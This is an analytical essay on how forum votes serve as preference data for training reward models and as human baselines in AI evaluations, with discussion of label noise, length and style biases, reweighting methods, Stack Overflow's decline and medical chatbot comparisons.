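Suppose votes put the more correct comment first in 70% of pairs, and a model agrees with the votes on 72% of pairs. If the model is equally likely to disagree with the votes whether they are right or wrong, it picks the more correct comment in 59% of pairs. That figure rises to 98% if the model disagrees only where the votes are wrong, and falls to 42% if it disagrees only where they are right. Only a comparison with expert judgments could show which figure is closest to the model's actual accuracy.

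A program can predict votes fairly well without judging correctness. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, converted SHP comments into points, with similar comments close together. For each new post, their program found the 150 most similar earlier posts and predicted that the comment most like the replies to those posts would have the higher score. It did not use data on which earlier comments had scored higher. The table compares it with a model that the Stanford researchers had trained on votes.

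| Subreddit | Correct predictions from typicality alone | Correct predictions by the model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|
| AskHistorians | 72% | 74% |
| AskHR | 71% | 75% |
| AskScienceFiction | 65% | 72% |
| AskSocialScience | 64% | 80% |
| ChangeMyView | 61% | 68% |
| AskBaking | 60% | 65% |
| AskCulinary | 57% | 72% |

On AskHistorians, choosing the more typical reply worked almost as well as training a model on the votes. Typical replies may be more accurate there because moderators enforce strict standards. But this method would reject a correct but unusual answer, and a model trained on votes may have learned a similar preference for typical replies.

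Gerard and Volkova warn against treating what a community accepts as what it endorses, because acceptance reflects the members most willing or able to take part. They used typicality in place of votes to train models for forums that had no preference data, including eating disorder support groups. In 54% to 58% of comparisons, AI judges, checked against domain experts, preferred these models' replies to those of models that only imitated the forums. The judges assessed relevance and authenticity, and a reply in an eating disorder forum could score well on both and still give dangerous advice.

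### Earlier experiments with vote data

In a 2021 Anthropic project, Askell and colleagues used votes for an intermediate stage of training. They took language models that had already learned from ordinary text, trained them on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then trained them on a much smaller set of pairs for a particular task. They called the middle stage preference model pretraining and hoped it would reduce the number of expensive human judgments needed in the last stage.

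In one training set built from Stack Exchange, each answer's level was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus one if the asker had accepted it. An answer with 12 upvotes and one with 20 are both at level 4, so they wouldn't be paired. If the asker accepted the answer with 12, it would be at level 5 and rank above the one with 20. Acceptance counts for about as much as doubling the votes. This method produced 5.8 million training pairs.

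Another 1.1 million pairs of comments came from Reddit. The comment with more upvotes counted as better, apparently regardless of which was posted first. The team chose subreddits it considered high-quality, including SkincareAddiction, where dermatologists later found the top-voted diagnoses only moderately accurate.

Pretraining on votes and Wikipedia edits helped the larger models learn from a few hundred or a few thousand task-specific pairs. This result is an average over seven tasks, which involved choosing better summaries, picking sensible endings to everyday scenarios and making moral judgments. These tasks had little in common with forum questions, so the models had probably learned something general about better and worse writing. The tasks didn't test whether the models could recognize factually correct answers.

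A rough division of answers into good and bad was more useful than their exact ranking. The researchers split each pair into two examples, which taught the model to call the winner good and the loser bad. Models pretrained this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate after 500 task-specific pairs, and about 2 points after 5,000. The researchers suspect that a model that has learned a community's detailed ranking must unlearn some of it when a new task ranks things differently.

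They also found that preference training transferred poorly unless the models were trained to imitate the preferred texts at the same time. Their explanation was that a model trained only to pick winners tends to rely on trivial features such as length and the frequency of particular words.

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, tried to fix such problems by adding pairs in which one answer should be better for a known reason. They began with votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange posts and then added five kinds of pair:

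- **Relevance:** an answer to the question beats an answer to a similar but different question.
- **Evidence:** an AI answer written with search results beats one written without them.
- **Truthfulness:** an AI answer beats a version in which an AI has replaced its claims with believable false ones.
- **Quality of evidence:** an AI answer based on relevant sources beats one based on irrelevant sources.
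- **Thoroughness:** an AI's combination of the two top-voted answers beats the lower-voted ones.

To test the models, the researchers had at least three people compare AI-written answers to 500 difficult research questions. A model trained only on votes agreed with the majority 38.3% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Adding relevance pairs lowered agreement to 34.2%, and adding the first kind of evidence pair raised it to 56.5%. With all five kinds, agreement reached 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%.

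The vote-trained model scored below chance when comparing AI answers, which were written in a very different style from the human-written forum answers that were its only training data. For example, people preferred GPT-4's answer to ChatGPT's 94% of the time, but the model agreed with them on only 28% of those pairs. This suggests that the model had learned features that distinguish good forum posts from bad ones but don't carry over to other writing, so the result doesn't mean that forum votes are usually wrong.

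On a separate set of 17,622 pairs of AI-written answers, the vote-trained model agreed with people 51.1% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer would have agreed 56.7% of the time. These tests measure agreement with human preferences, and the annotators could have missed factual errors too. The researchers didn't separately test how often their finished model caught the answers with planted false claims.

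### Random errors and systematic errors

A vote can be wrong because of chance, as when a reader misclicks or happens to see one comment first. If such errors are equally likely to favor either answer, they weaken the lesson without reversing it. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and someone flips 20% of the labels at random. The share favoring A becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

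The reward difference that fits these labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still has the higher reward. Flipping 40% of the labels would leave A preferred in 58% of them, which is enough to rank it first if there are many labels.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets, including one made from Chatbot Arena votes, and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on them. Accuracy changed little until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. The models became less certain, and their predicted preferences moved toward 50%, but they mostly kept choosing the same answers.

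With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. "Changed little" understates this loss, because random guessing is already right half the time. If a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, it keeps 93% of its accuracy but loses a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

Systematic errors are different because they all push in the same direction. Suppose longer answers win 60% of pairs in which the answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model fits these votes by giving the longer answer an extra reward of

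ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

This remains true with a thousand pairs or a million. More data only makes the estimate of voters' taste for length more precise.

The harm depends on how well voters recognize correct answers. Suppose a correct answer beats an equally long incorrect one 65% of the time, because many readers have tried both. The reward for correctness is then 0.62, and a short correct answer still ranks above a long incorrect one. If readers can rarely check the answers, and the correct one wins only 55% of the time, the reward for correctness is just 0.20 and the long incorrect answer ranks higher. For flaws that voters hardly notice, such as insecure code, the reward for correctness would be close to zero, so style would determine which answer ranks higher.

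A mild preference among voters can also become a fixed rule in the model. If voters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model that gives length even a small bonus ranks the longer one first every time.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes what happens when another model trains on such rewards. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, with a penalty of strength λ, a reward difference of d multiplies the odds of producing the higher-reward answer rather than the other by exp(d/λ). With λ = 1, the length bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5. With λ = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 58. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but a weaker penalty gives the bias more influence.

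Their main concern is paid raters who judge distressing material for long hours. They suggest that stress might lead many of them to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fifth of the judgments came from raters whose preferences had shifted by 15 percentage points, an even split would become 53% to 47%, which adds about 0.12 to the reward difference. They propose a way to test this hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured such an effect in RLHF data.

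Forum voters aren't under that kind of strain, but the same paper's arithmetic for raters who influence one another applies to them. Positive correlation between raters makes their judgments worth fewer independent ones. For a group of n raters with correlation ρ, the number of judgments shrinks by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

If 200 people vote on an answer after seeing each other's votes, and the correlation between any two votes is 0.1, their votes provide about as much information as 10 independent votes. Herding therefore makes scores noisier than they would be with the same number of independent votes, but it doesn't by itself favor long or wrong answers.

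### Attempts to correct the bias

One remedy is to find the features that a model overvalues and train it to ignore them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Reward models and AI judges then chose between the two versions, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

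The reward models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with most of the human judges in 39.4% of cases. People were a little less likely to choose the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choice), while the reward models were more likely to (+0.36).

Some of the models' preference for lists and jargon could come from the training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used lists, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The preference for lists isn't entirely a mistake, since the human judges in the experiment often liked them too, and the models disagreed with people least on that feature. The preference for jargon looks more like a mistake, because people had chosen the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time in the training data, and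 the models disagreed with the judges about it more than half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as the worse answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on a standard test of reward models stayed about the same. Someone has to identify the bias in advance for this method to work. A developer working with forum votes could write such pairs for length or politeness, but would need experts to write them for outdated medical advice.

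*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) describes another remedy, which doesn't require anyone to identify the bias. The method uses a small set of trusted judgments to decide how much weight each training pair gets. It repeatedly estimates how the model's performance on the trusted set would change if a given pair counted slightly more, then adjusts all the weights.

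The training data were 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena, and the trusted set contained 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, judged by qualified annotators or automatic checks. The researchers measured error as the average of −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the preferred answer, so guessing 50% every time gives 0.693. On new technical pairs, a small reward model trained on the votes scored 0.663 with equal weights, barely better than guessing, and 0.557 with learned weights.

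The figure of 0.663 may understate how well the equal-weight model ranked answers, because this measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Still, reweighting the same votes made them much more useful for technical questions, which suggests that some kinds of vote are much better guides than others. The weights also undid most of the harm from adding votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or manipulators.

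The researchers also analyzed a simplified mathematical model in which the labels are slightly but systematically wrong on about half of the examples. Training on all the data and then on a small correct set left an error that remained however much biased data they added. Choosing which examples to train on reduced the error toward zero, but only because the other half of the labels were right. If voters can't tell secure code from insecure code on any kind of question, no way of weighting the examples can extract that information from their votes.

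These methods make a few thousand expert judgments more valuable, because experts can correct what a model learns from a much larger number of votes. Neither study applied its method to question-and-answer data. That would be a natural next test, because the experts could also measure how often the votes were right.

### The shrinking supply of votes

Stack Overflow now produces very little new data of this kind. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports these counts of new questions from the company's public database:

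| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (launch of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The count fell by about 99% between the launch of ChatGPT and September 2026. It omits deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the real fall is probably a little steeper. AI isn't the only cause, since the count had already almost halved by late 2022, and many programmers blame the site's habit of closing questions and its harsh treatment of beginners.

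Developers were adopting AI tools over the same period. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share who said they used them rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. A programmer who asks an AI assistant about an error message gets an answer in a private chat, where nobody else can vote on it or point out a mistake.

These counts cover questions, not votes, and voting may have fallen less because readers can still vote on old answers. *Stack Overflow* (2026), from the technology news site Slashdot, quotes a senior vice president at the company, who responded to reports of its decline by arguing that the site's knowledge hasn't disappeared and that people have changed how they reach it. That is a fair point about long-established languages, but it applies much less to software released since 2023, about which few people have asked or answered questions on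 the site.

Having fewer voters mainly adds random error. With independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, going from 11 voters to three lowers the majority's accuracy from 75% to 65%. Reward models can tolerate a lot of this noise if they are trained on enough pairs.

A change in who votes could do more harm. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that high-reputation members withdrew at an accelerating rate in a University of Auckland study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. Reputation was at least a weak sign of safer answers in the study of Java security code. If the people who notice subtle errors leave first, the remaining votes will contain more of the shared mistakes that extra data can't remove.

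Some recent votes may also be on AI-written answers. SHP includes only posts from before 2023, so people probably wrote nearly all of its comments. The question counts don't measure what share of later answers are AI-written. A developer who adds recent votes to get more training data could therefore be training a model on readers' preferences among answers that another model wrote.

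## Top-voted answers as the human baseline for AI

Researchers also use voted answers to test finished models. They have a model answer a forum question, then ask raters whether they prefer its answer or the top-voted one. This compares the model only with one volunteer's post, which may have reached the top because of good timing. Even so, when raters mostly choose the model's answers, people tend to conclude that AI has beaten humans.

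Raters' preference for an AI's answers over top-voted ones doesn't show that the AI is right more often. Suppose the top-voted answer is correct on 60% of questions and the AI's on 55%, independently. Suppose also that raters choose the AI's more polished answer 75% of the time when both answers are right or both are wrong (51% of questions), 90% of the time when only the AI is right (22%), and half the time when only the top-voted answer is right (27%). They would then prefer the AI's answer on 72% of questions overall.

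### One model against two baselines

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared one model with two sets of human answers. The model was a version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that they had trained to search the web and support its answers with quotations. The questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the subreddit Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations. The strongest version wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one.

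Raters preferred the AI model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, and to answers by paid contractors using the same browsing tool 56% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to reward differences of 0.80 and 0.24, which imply that raters would prefer the contractors' answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers about 64% of the time.

That estimate assumes that raters judged the same way in both tests, which is doubtful. In the contractor test, raters followed detailed criteria and saw the references behind each answer. For the Reddit test, the researchers hired new raters, gave them brief instructions, removed the model's references and told them to check doubtful claims with a search engine. Some of the difference between 69% and 56% may come from these changes.

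The human answers also differed in effort. The contractors usually had a degree, earned an hourly wage and spent about 15 minutes on each answer. On Reddit, according to Nakano and colleagues, many ELI5 questions "only ever get a small number of low-effort answers". Nakano and colleagues considered the contractor test more meaningful, partly because Reddit answers looked so different that raters might guess which was which. Some Reddit answers also relied on links that raters were told not to open.

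Another of their reasons is that people on ELI5 want original, simplified explanations, and the researchers didn't want to judge answers by that standard. A Reddit author who gave the asker a good homemade analogy may have lost the comparison because of it.

OpenAI described the model and the contractors as similar in factual accuracy, so raters' 56% preference for the model must mostly reflect other qualities.

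Forum answers had been much harder to beat a few months before. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) found that raters preferred the human answer 68% of the time and their model's answer 14% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the model scored 23%, compared with 69% for WebGPT. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Krishna and colleagues used the longest human answer to each question, not the highest-voted one. Still, even a weak baseline can show progress if it stays roughly the same across models.

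### ChatGPT and the top comment on skin conditions

*Comparing the Quality of Patient Guidance on Dermatologic Care* (2025), in the journal Cutis, compares ChatGPT 3.5's answers with the most upvoted Reddit comments on 20 questions. The questions came from popular posts in seven subreddits on conditions such as eczema, acne and psoriasis. A dermatologist and a dermatology resident scored both sets of answers from 1 to 5.

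| Quality | Average score, ChatGPT | Average score, top Reddit comment | Rater agreement (kappa), ChatGPT | Rater agreement (kappa), Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.63 | 2.60 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Appropriateness | 4.55 | 2.58 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Safety | 4.88 | 2.80 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Specificity | 4.25 | 3.80 | 0.31 | −0.02 |

ChatGPT's lead was significant on every measure except specificity. Reddit commenters often describe what worked for them, which can be very specific without being good advice for others.

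The raters agreed only weakly on the accuracy of the Reddit comments, but this is unlikely to explain a two-point gap in the averages. It matters more for judging which comments were accurate. If we treat the kappa of 0.20 as the reliability of one rater, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.33, so about two thirds of the variation in the comments' accuracy scores would be noise.

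The raters and the choice of posts can both affect such scores. In the earlier study of 300 Reddit posts, which had photos, top comments averaged 3.28 for accuracy. The Cutis researchers left out posts with photos because ChatGPT 3.5 couldn't read them. They had also predicted that ChatGPT would do better, and the article doesn't mention hiding the source of each answer from the raters.

They graded no lower-voted comments. The 2.60 could mean that voters passed over better advice or that nobody in the thread had given any.

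### Physicians who answer for free

The best-known comparison of this kind, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), selected human answers by their writers' credentials. It drew 195 exchanges at random from the subreddit AskDocs, whose moderators check the credentials of health professionals. It compared the first reply by a verified physician, whatever its score, with an answer from ChatGPT 3.5. Three health professionals judged each pair without knowing which answer was which.

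Evaluators preferred the chatbot's replies to those of physicians on AskDocs in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Voters' poor judgment can't explain this, because votes played no part in choosing the replies. But the physicians were volunteers replying to strangers, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for the chatbot's.

Length seems to account for part of the chatbot's lead. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, raters preferred the chatbot 78.6% of the time overall, 71.4% when the physician's reply was of above-median length, and 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. That quarter began at only about 62 words, so many of its replies were still far shorter than the chatbot's. But physicians who wrote more had probably also thought more about the question, so length may not explain the whole drop.

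Raters can prefer an answer that they score lower for quality. In one exchange, someone had run into a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed the warning signs and said to go to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. Raters scored this reply 4.67 out of 5 for quality and the chatbot's 4.33, yet all three preferred the chatbot's, which scored 4.67 for empathy against the physician's 2.33. The raters were co-authors of the study, and they didn't score accuracy separately.

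*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* describes a similar test with doctors' answers to questions about inflammatory bowel disease. The table compares the two.

| Human answers | Human answers rated good or very good | ChatGPT's answers rated good or very good | Evaluations preferring ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer physicians on AskDocs | 22.1% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| Doctors on inflammatory bowel disease | 69.4% | 76% | 48.4% |

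ChatGPT's ratings were almost the same in both tests, but the share of human answers rated good or very good was three times as high in the second. The questions and raters also differed, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the doctors' effort. A reader who saw only the last column might think ChatGPT got much worse.

Chatbots also did less well in other tests against doctors' professional replies. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated physicians' and a chatbot's replies to people with cancer. The panel found the two about equally trustworthy on patient education. On medical decisions, it rated the chatbot's replies slightly trustworthy or not trustworthy at all 49% of the time, compared with 7% for physicians' replies.

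In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of medication advice, physicians outperformed ChatGPT even though their answers were much shorter (a median of 77 words against 186). Longer answers don't always rate higher. However, the raters recognized ChatGPT's answers in 209 of 210 cases, so any prejudice against AI could have lowered its ratings.

### How questions and raters affect the result

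Popular questions are unrepresentative because they usually concern common problems. Many websites cover these problems, so a model has probably learned the standard answers. The Cutis study used popular posts selected for clarity, which probably made the questions easier still. The random sample from AskDocs avoids this bias, though it includes only questions that a physician chose to answer.

Comparisons with experts can have the same fault. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, chatbots scored higher than an expert group on the accuracy and completeness of their answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. The researchers had deliberately picked questions they expected chatbots to answer correctly. That choice is reasonable for a study of everyday patient questions, but the results are weak evidence of how chatbots would compare with surgeons on difficult ones.

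The choice of raters also matters. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* reports that young people rated ChatGPT's answers significantly above those of health professionals for relevance and usefulness, while health professionals' ratings showed no significant difference. Forum voters are more like the young people than the health professionals, so laypeople who compare an AI answer with a top-voted one may repeat the voters' mistakes.

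Expert raters can also be swayed by tone. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found that AI replies scored about one standard deviation higher on empathy than physicians' replies. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen physician's reply about 76% of the time. The review notes that AI has no time pressure or emotional exhaustion. Another review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

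Raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer also affect their scores. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* describes a repeat of the AskDocs comparison in which a large sample of people online also rated the chatbot's replies higher. But they rated replies as more empathetic when they thought a physician had written them, and the highest scores went to chatbot replies that the researchers had labelled as a physician's. Hiding the source is therefore essential, and removing names is not enough when raters can guess the source from an answer's length and polish.

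### Models that have already read the thread

Because forum threads are public, a language model may have been trained on the question, the top-voted answer and the comments that corrected it. If the model then writes a better answer than the top-voted one, it may have combined what several people in the thread wrote. Such an answer could be useful to a reader, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a question nobody had discussed.

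Krishna and colleagues found a related problem in the ELI5 dataset, where many of the validation questions, which researchers use to check a model during development, resemble training questions. For each of 300 validation questions, a program retrieved the seven most similar training questions, and three paid workers judged whether any asked roughly the same thing. For 81% of the validation questions, at least one did.

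The workers agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.29). An automatic classifier found such duplicates for just 46% of the same questions, but it often missed paraphrased questions, so the true share is probably closer to the workers' figure. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021) confirmed the overlap by another method but found much less of it in a newer version of the dataset.

When test questions overlap with training questions, a program can score well by copying an old answer. Krishna and colleagues took the longest answer to any of the seven similar training questions and submitted it unchanged. This beat two earlier AI systems on ROUGE-L, an automatic score for how much of a text's wording matches human reference answers. ROUGE-L was also a poor measure of answer quality, since repeating the question five times beat both systems on the validation set. Krishna and colleagues'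 own model scored 24.4 and the human answers scored 21.2, although raters preferred the human answers.

Duplicates in the training data didn't make that model better than people. It was small by today's standards, and a larger model can memorize far more of its training data. WebGPT's browser blocked Reddit and Quora, along with any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer. This prevented copying during the test, though GPT-3 could have learned from the same threads in its original training.

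A stricter check is to use questions posted after the model's training data ended. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) splits Stack Overflow questions this way, at April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and June 2024 for GPT-4o. This check is becoming difficult because few people now post new questions there, and AI may have written some of the newer "human" answers.

### Forum answers in recent evaluations

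Researchers still use forum answers as the human baseline for AI. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared accepted answers from Stack Overflow with those of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and two other models. Nineteen engineers with one to three years of experience rated the answers to 363 questions about languages for designing computer chips.

The engineers found the AI's answer more readable 58.3% of the time and the accepted one 35.1% of the time. But they marked 65.7% of the AI answers as redundant, compared with 4.4% of the accepted ones, usually because the AI offered several alternative solutions. This suggests that length doesn't always help a model, at least when raters are asked specifically about unnecessary text. Knowing which answer was accepted may also have influenced the engineers' ratings.

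Hu and colleagues call the accepted answers "human expert" answers, although the asker chose them and nobody checked the qualifications of the people who wrote them. The raters hired by Amendola and colleagues often preferred an answer that the asker hadn't accepted, so a baseline of accepted answers may leave out one that raters would like better. Almost half of the AI answers (49.0%) didn't fully cover the accepted answer. Hu and colleagues rightly warn against counting these as wrong, since a question can have more than one good solution.

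In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) took 50 recent AskDocs questions and compared the most upvoted reply to each from a verified physician with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four doctors rated all the answers on ten qualities, including accuracy, safety and empathy. On nine of the ten, at least 45% of the ratings for the physicians' replies were negative. More than 90% of the ratings for Gemini's answers were positive on nine qualities, and more than 90% of those for GPT-5's were positive on seven.

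The researchers say they included the Reddit replies as examples of what people find online, not as a benchmark of physicians' performance. That limit is sensible because the questions were among the newest on the forum, so the replies may have had few votes to separate them, and volunteers writing quick replies weren't trying to satisfy ten criteria.

Large margins over a weak baseline also make it harder to compare AI models with each other. Suppose raters prefer one model to the top-voted answer 95% of the time and another 97% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the second would beat the first in about 63% of direct comparisons, even though their scores against the baseline differ by only two percentage points.

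Some researchers now take their human answers from medical services. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions that physicians had answered on a public telehealth site. The study examined emotional content, reading level and disclaimers, and did not test whether the answers were correct.

### What a sound baseline needs

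Which human answers make the right baseline depends on the claim being tested. The top-voted answer is a reasonable choice for testing whether people would do better to ask a chatbot than to read a forum, because many visitors read it. But visitors can also read the rest of the page, and questions in the ELI5 data have about 12 human answers on average. A fair test of the forum would show raters the whole thread, including any corrections.

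A claim that AI matches experts requires comparing its answers with those of people who have known qualifications, enough time, and a reason to do the job well. These people should have the same tools as the model and know what the raters will look for. The WebGPT contractors met most of these conditions, though they were educated generalists rather than specialists in each subject. Several experts should answer each question, since two experts may differ from each other as much as either differs from the model.

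Reports often omit details that readers need to judge a baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those gave a time limit for the people who took the test. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 papers that used people to evaluate long AI-written texts and found that they often omitted important parts of the study design.

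*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, says developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI's, or explain why they have no human baseline. The same rules would suit question answering, but a researcher who takes answers from a forum can't meet most of them, because nobody recorded who wrote the answers, how long they took or what they looked up.

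The questions should be a random sample that includes hard and obscure ones, preferably posted after the model's training cutoff. It takes about 270 independent questions to reduce the margin of error on a preference rate to six percentage points, the size of WebGPT's lead over the contractors. With 20 questions, the margin is about 22 points.

Raters should know the subject and score correctness before saying which answer they prefer. Krishna and colleagues' raters, mostly computer science graduate students, said they struggled to judge answers on unfamiliar technical topics, even with access to Wikipedia. Asking for references with both the human and AI answers makes them easier to check, but only if raters open the sources, which Community Notes raters often seem not to have done.

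Researchers can control for answer length by giving the human and the model the same word limit, or by reporting results separately for answers of similar length, as Ayers and colleagues did in part. However, cutting the model's answer to 50 words could remove a warning that the asker needed.

It would also help to blindly grade the top-voted answer, a lower-voted answer from the same thread and an expert's answer alongside the AI's. The expert's answer would show how demanding the forum baseline was. The lower-voted answer would show whether voters had picked the more accurate one, which none of these comparisons tested.
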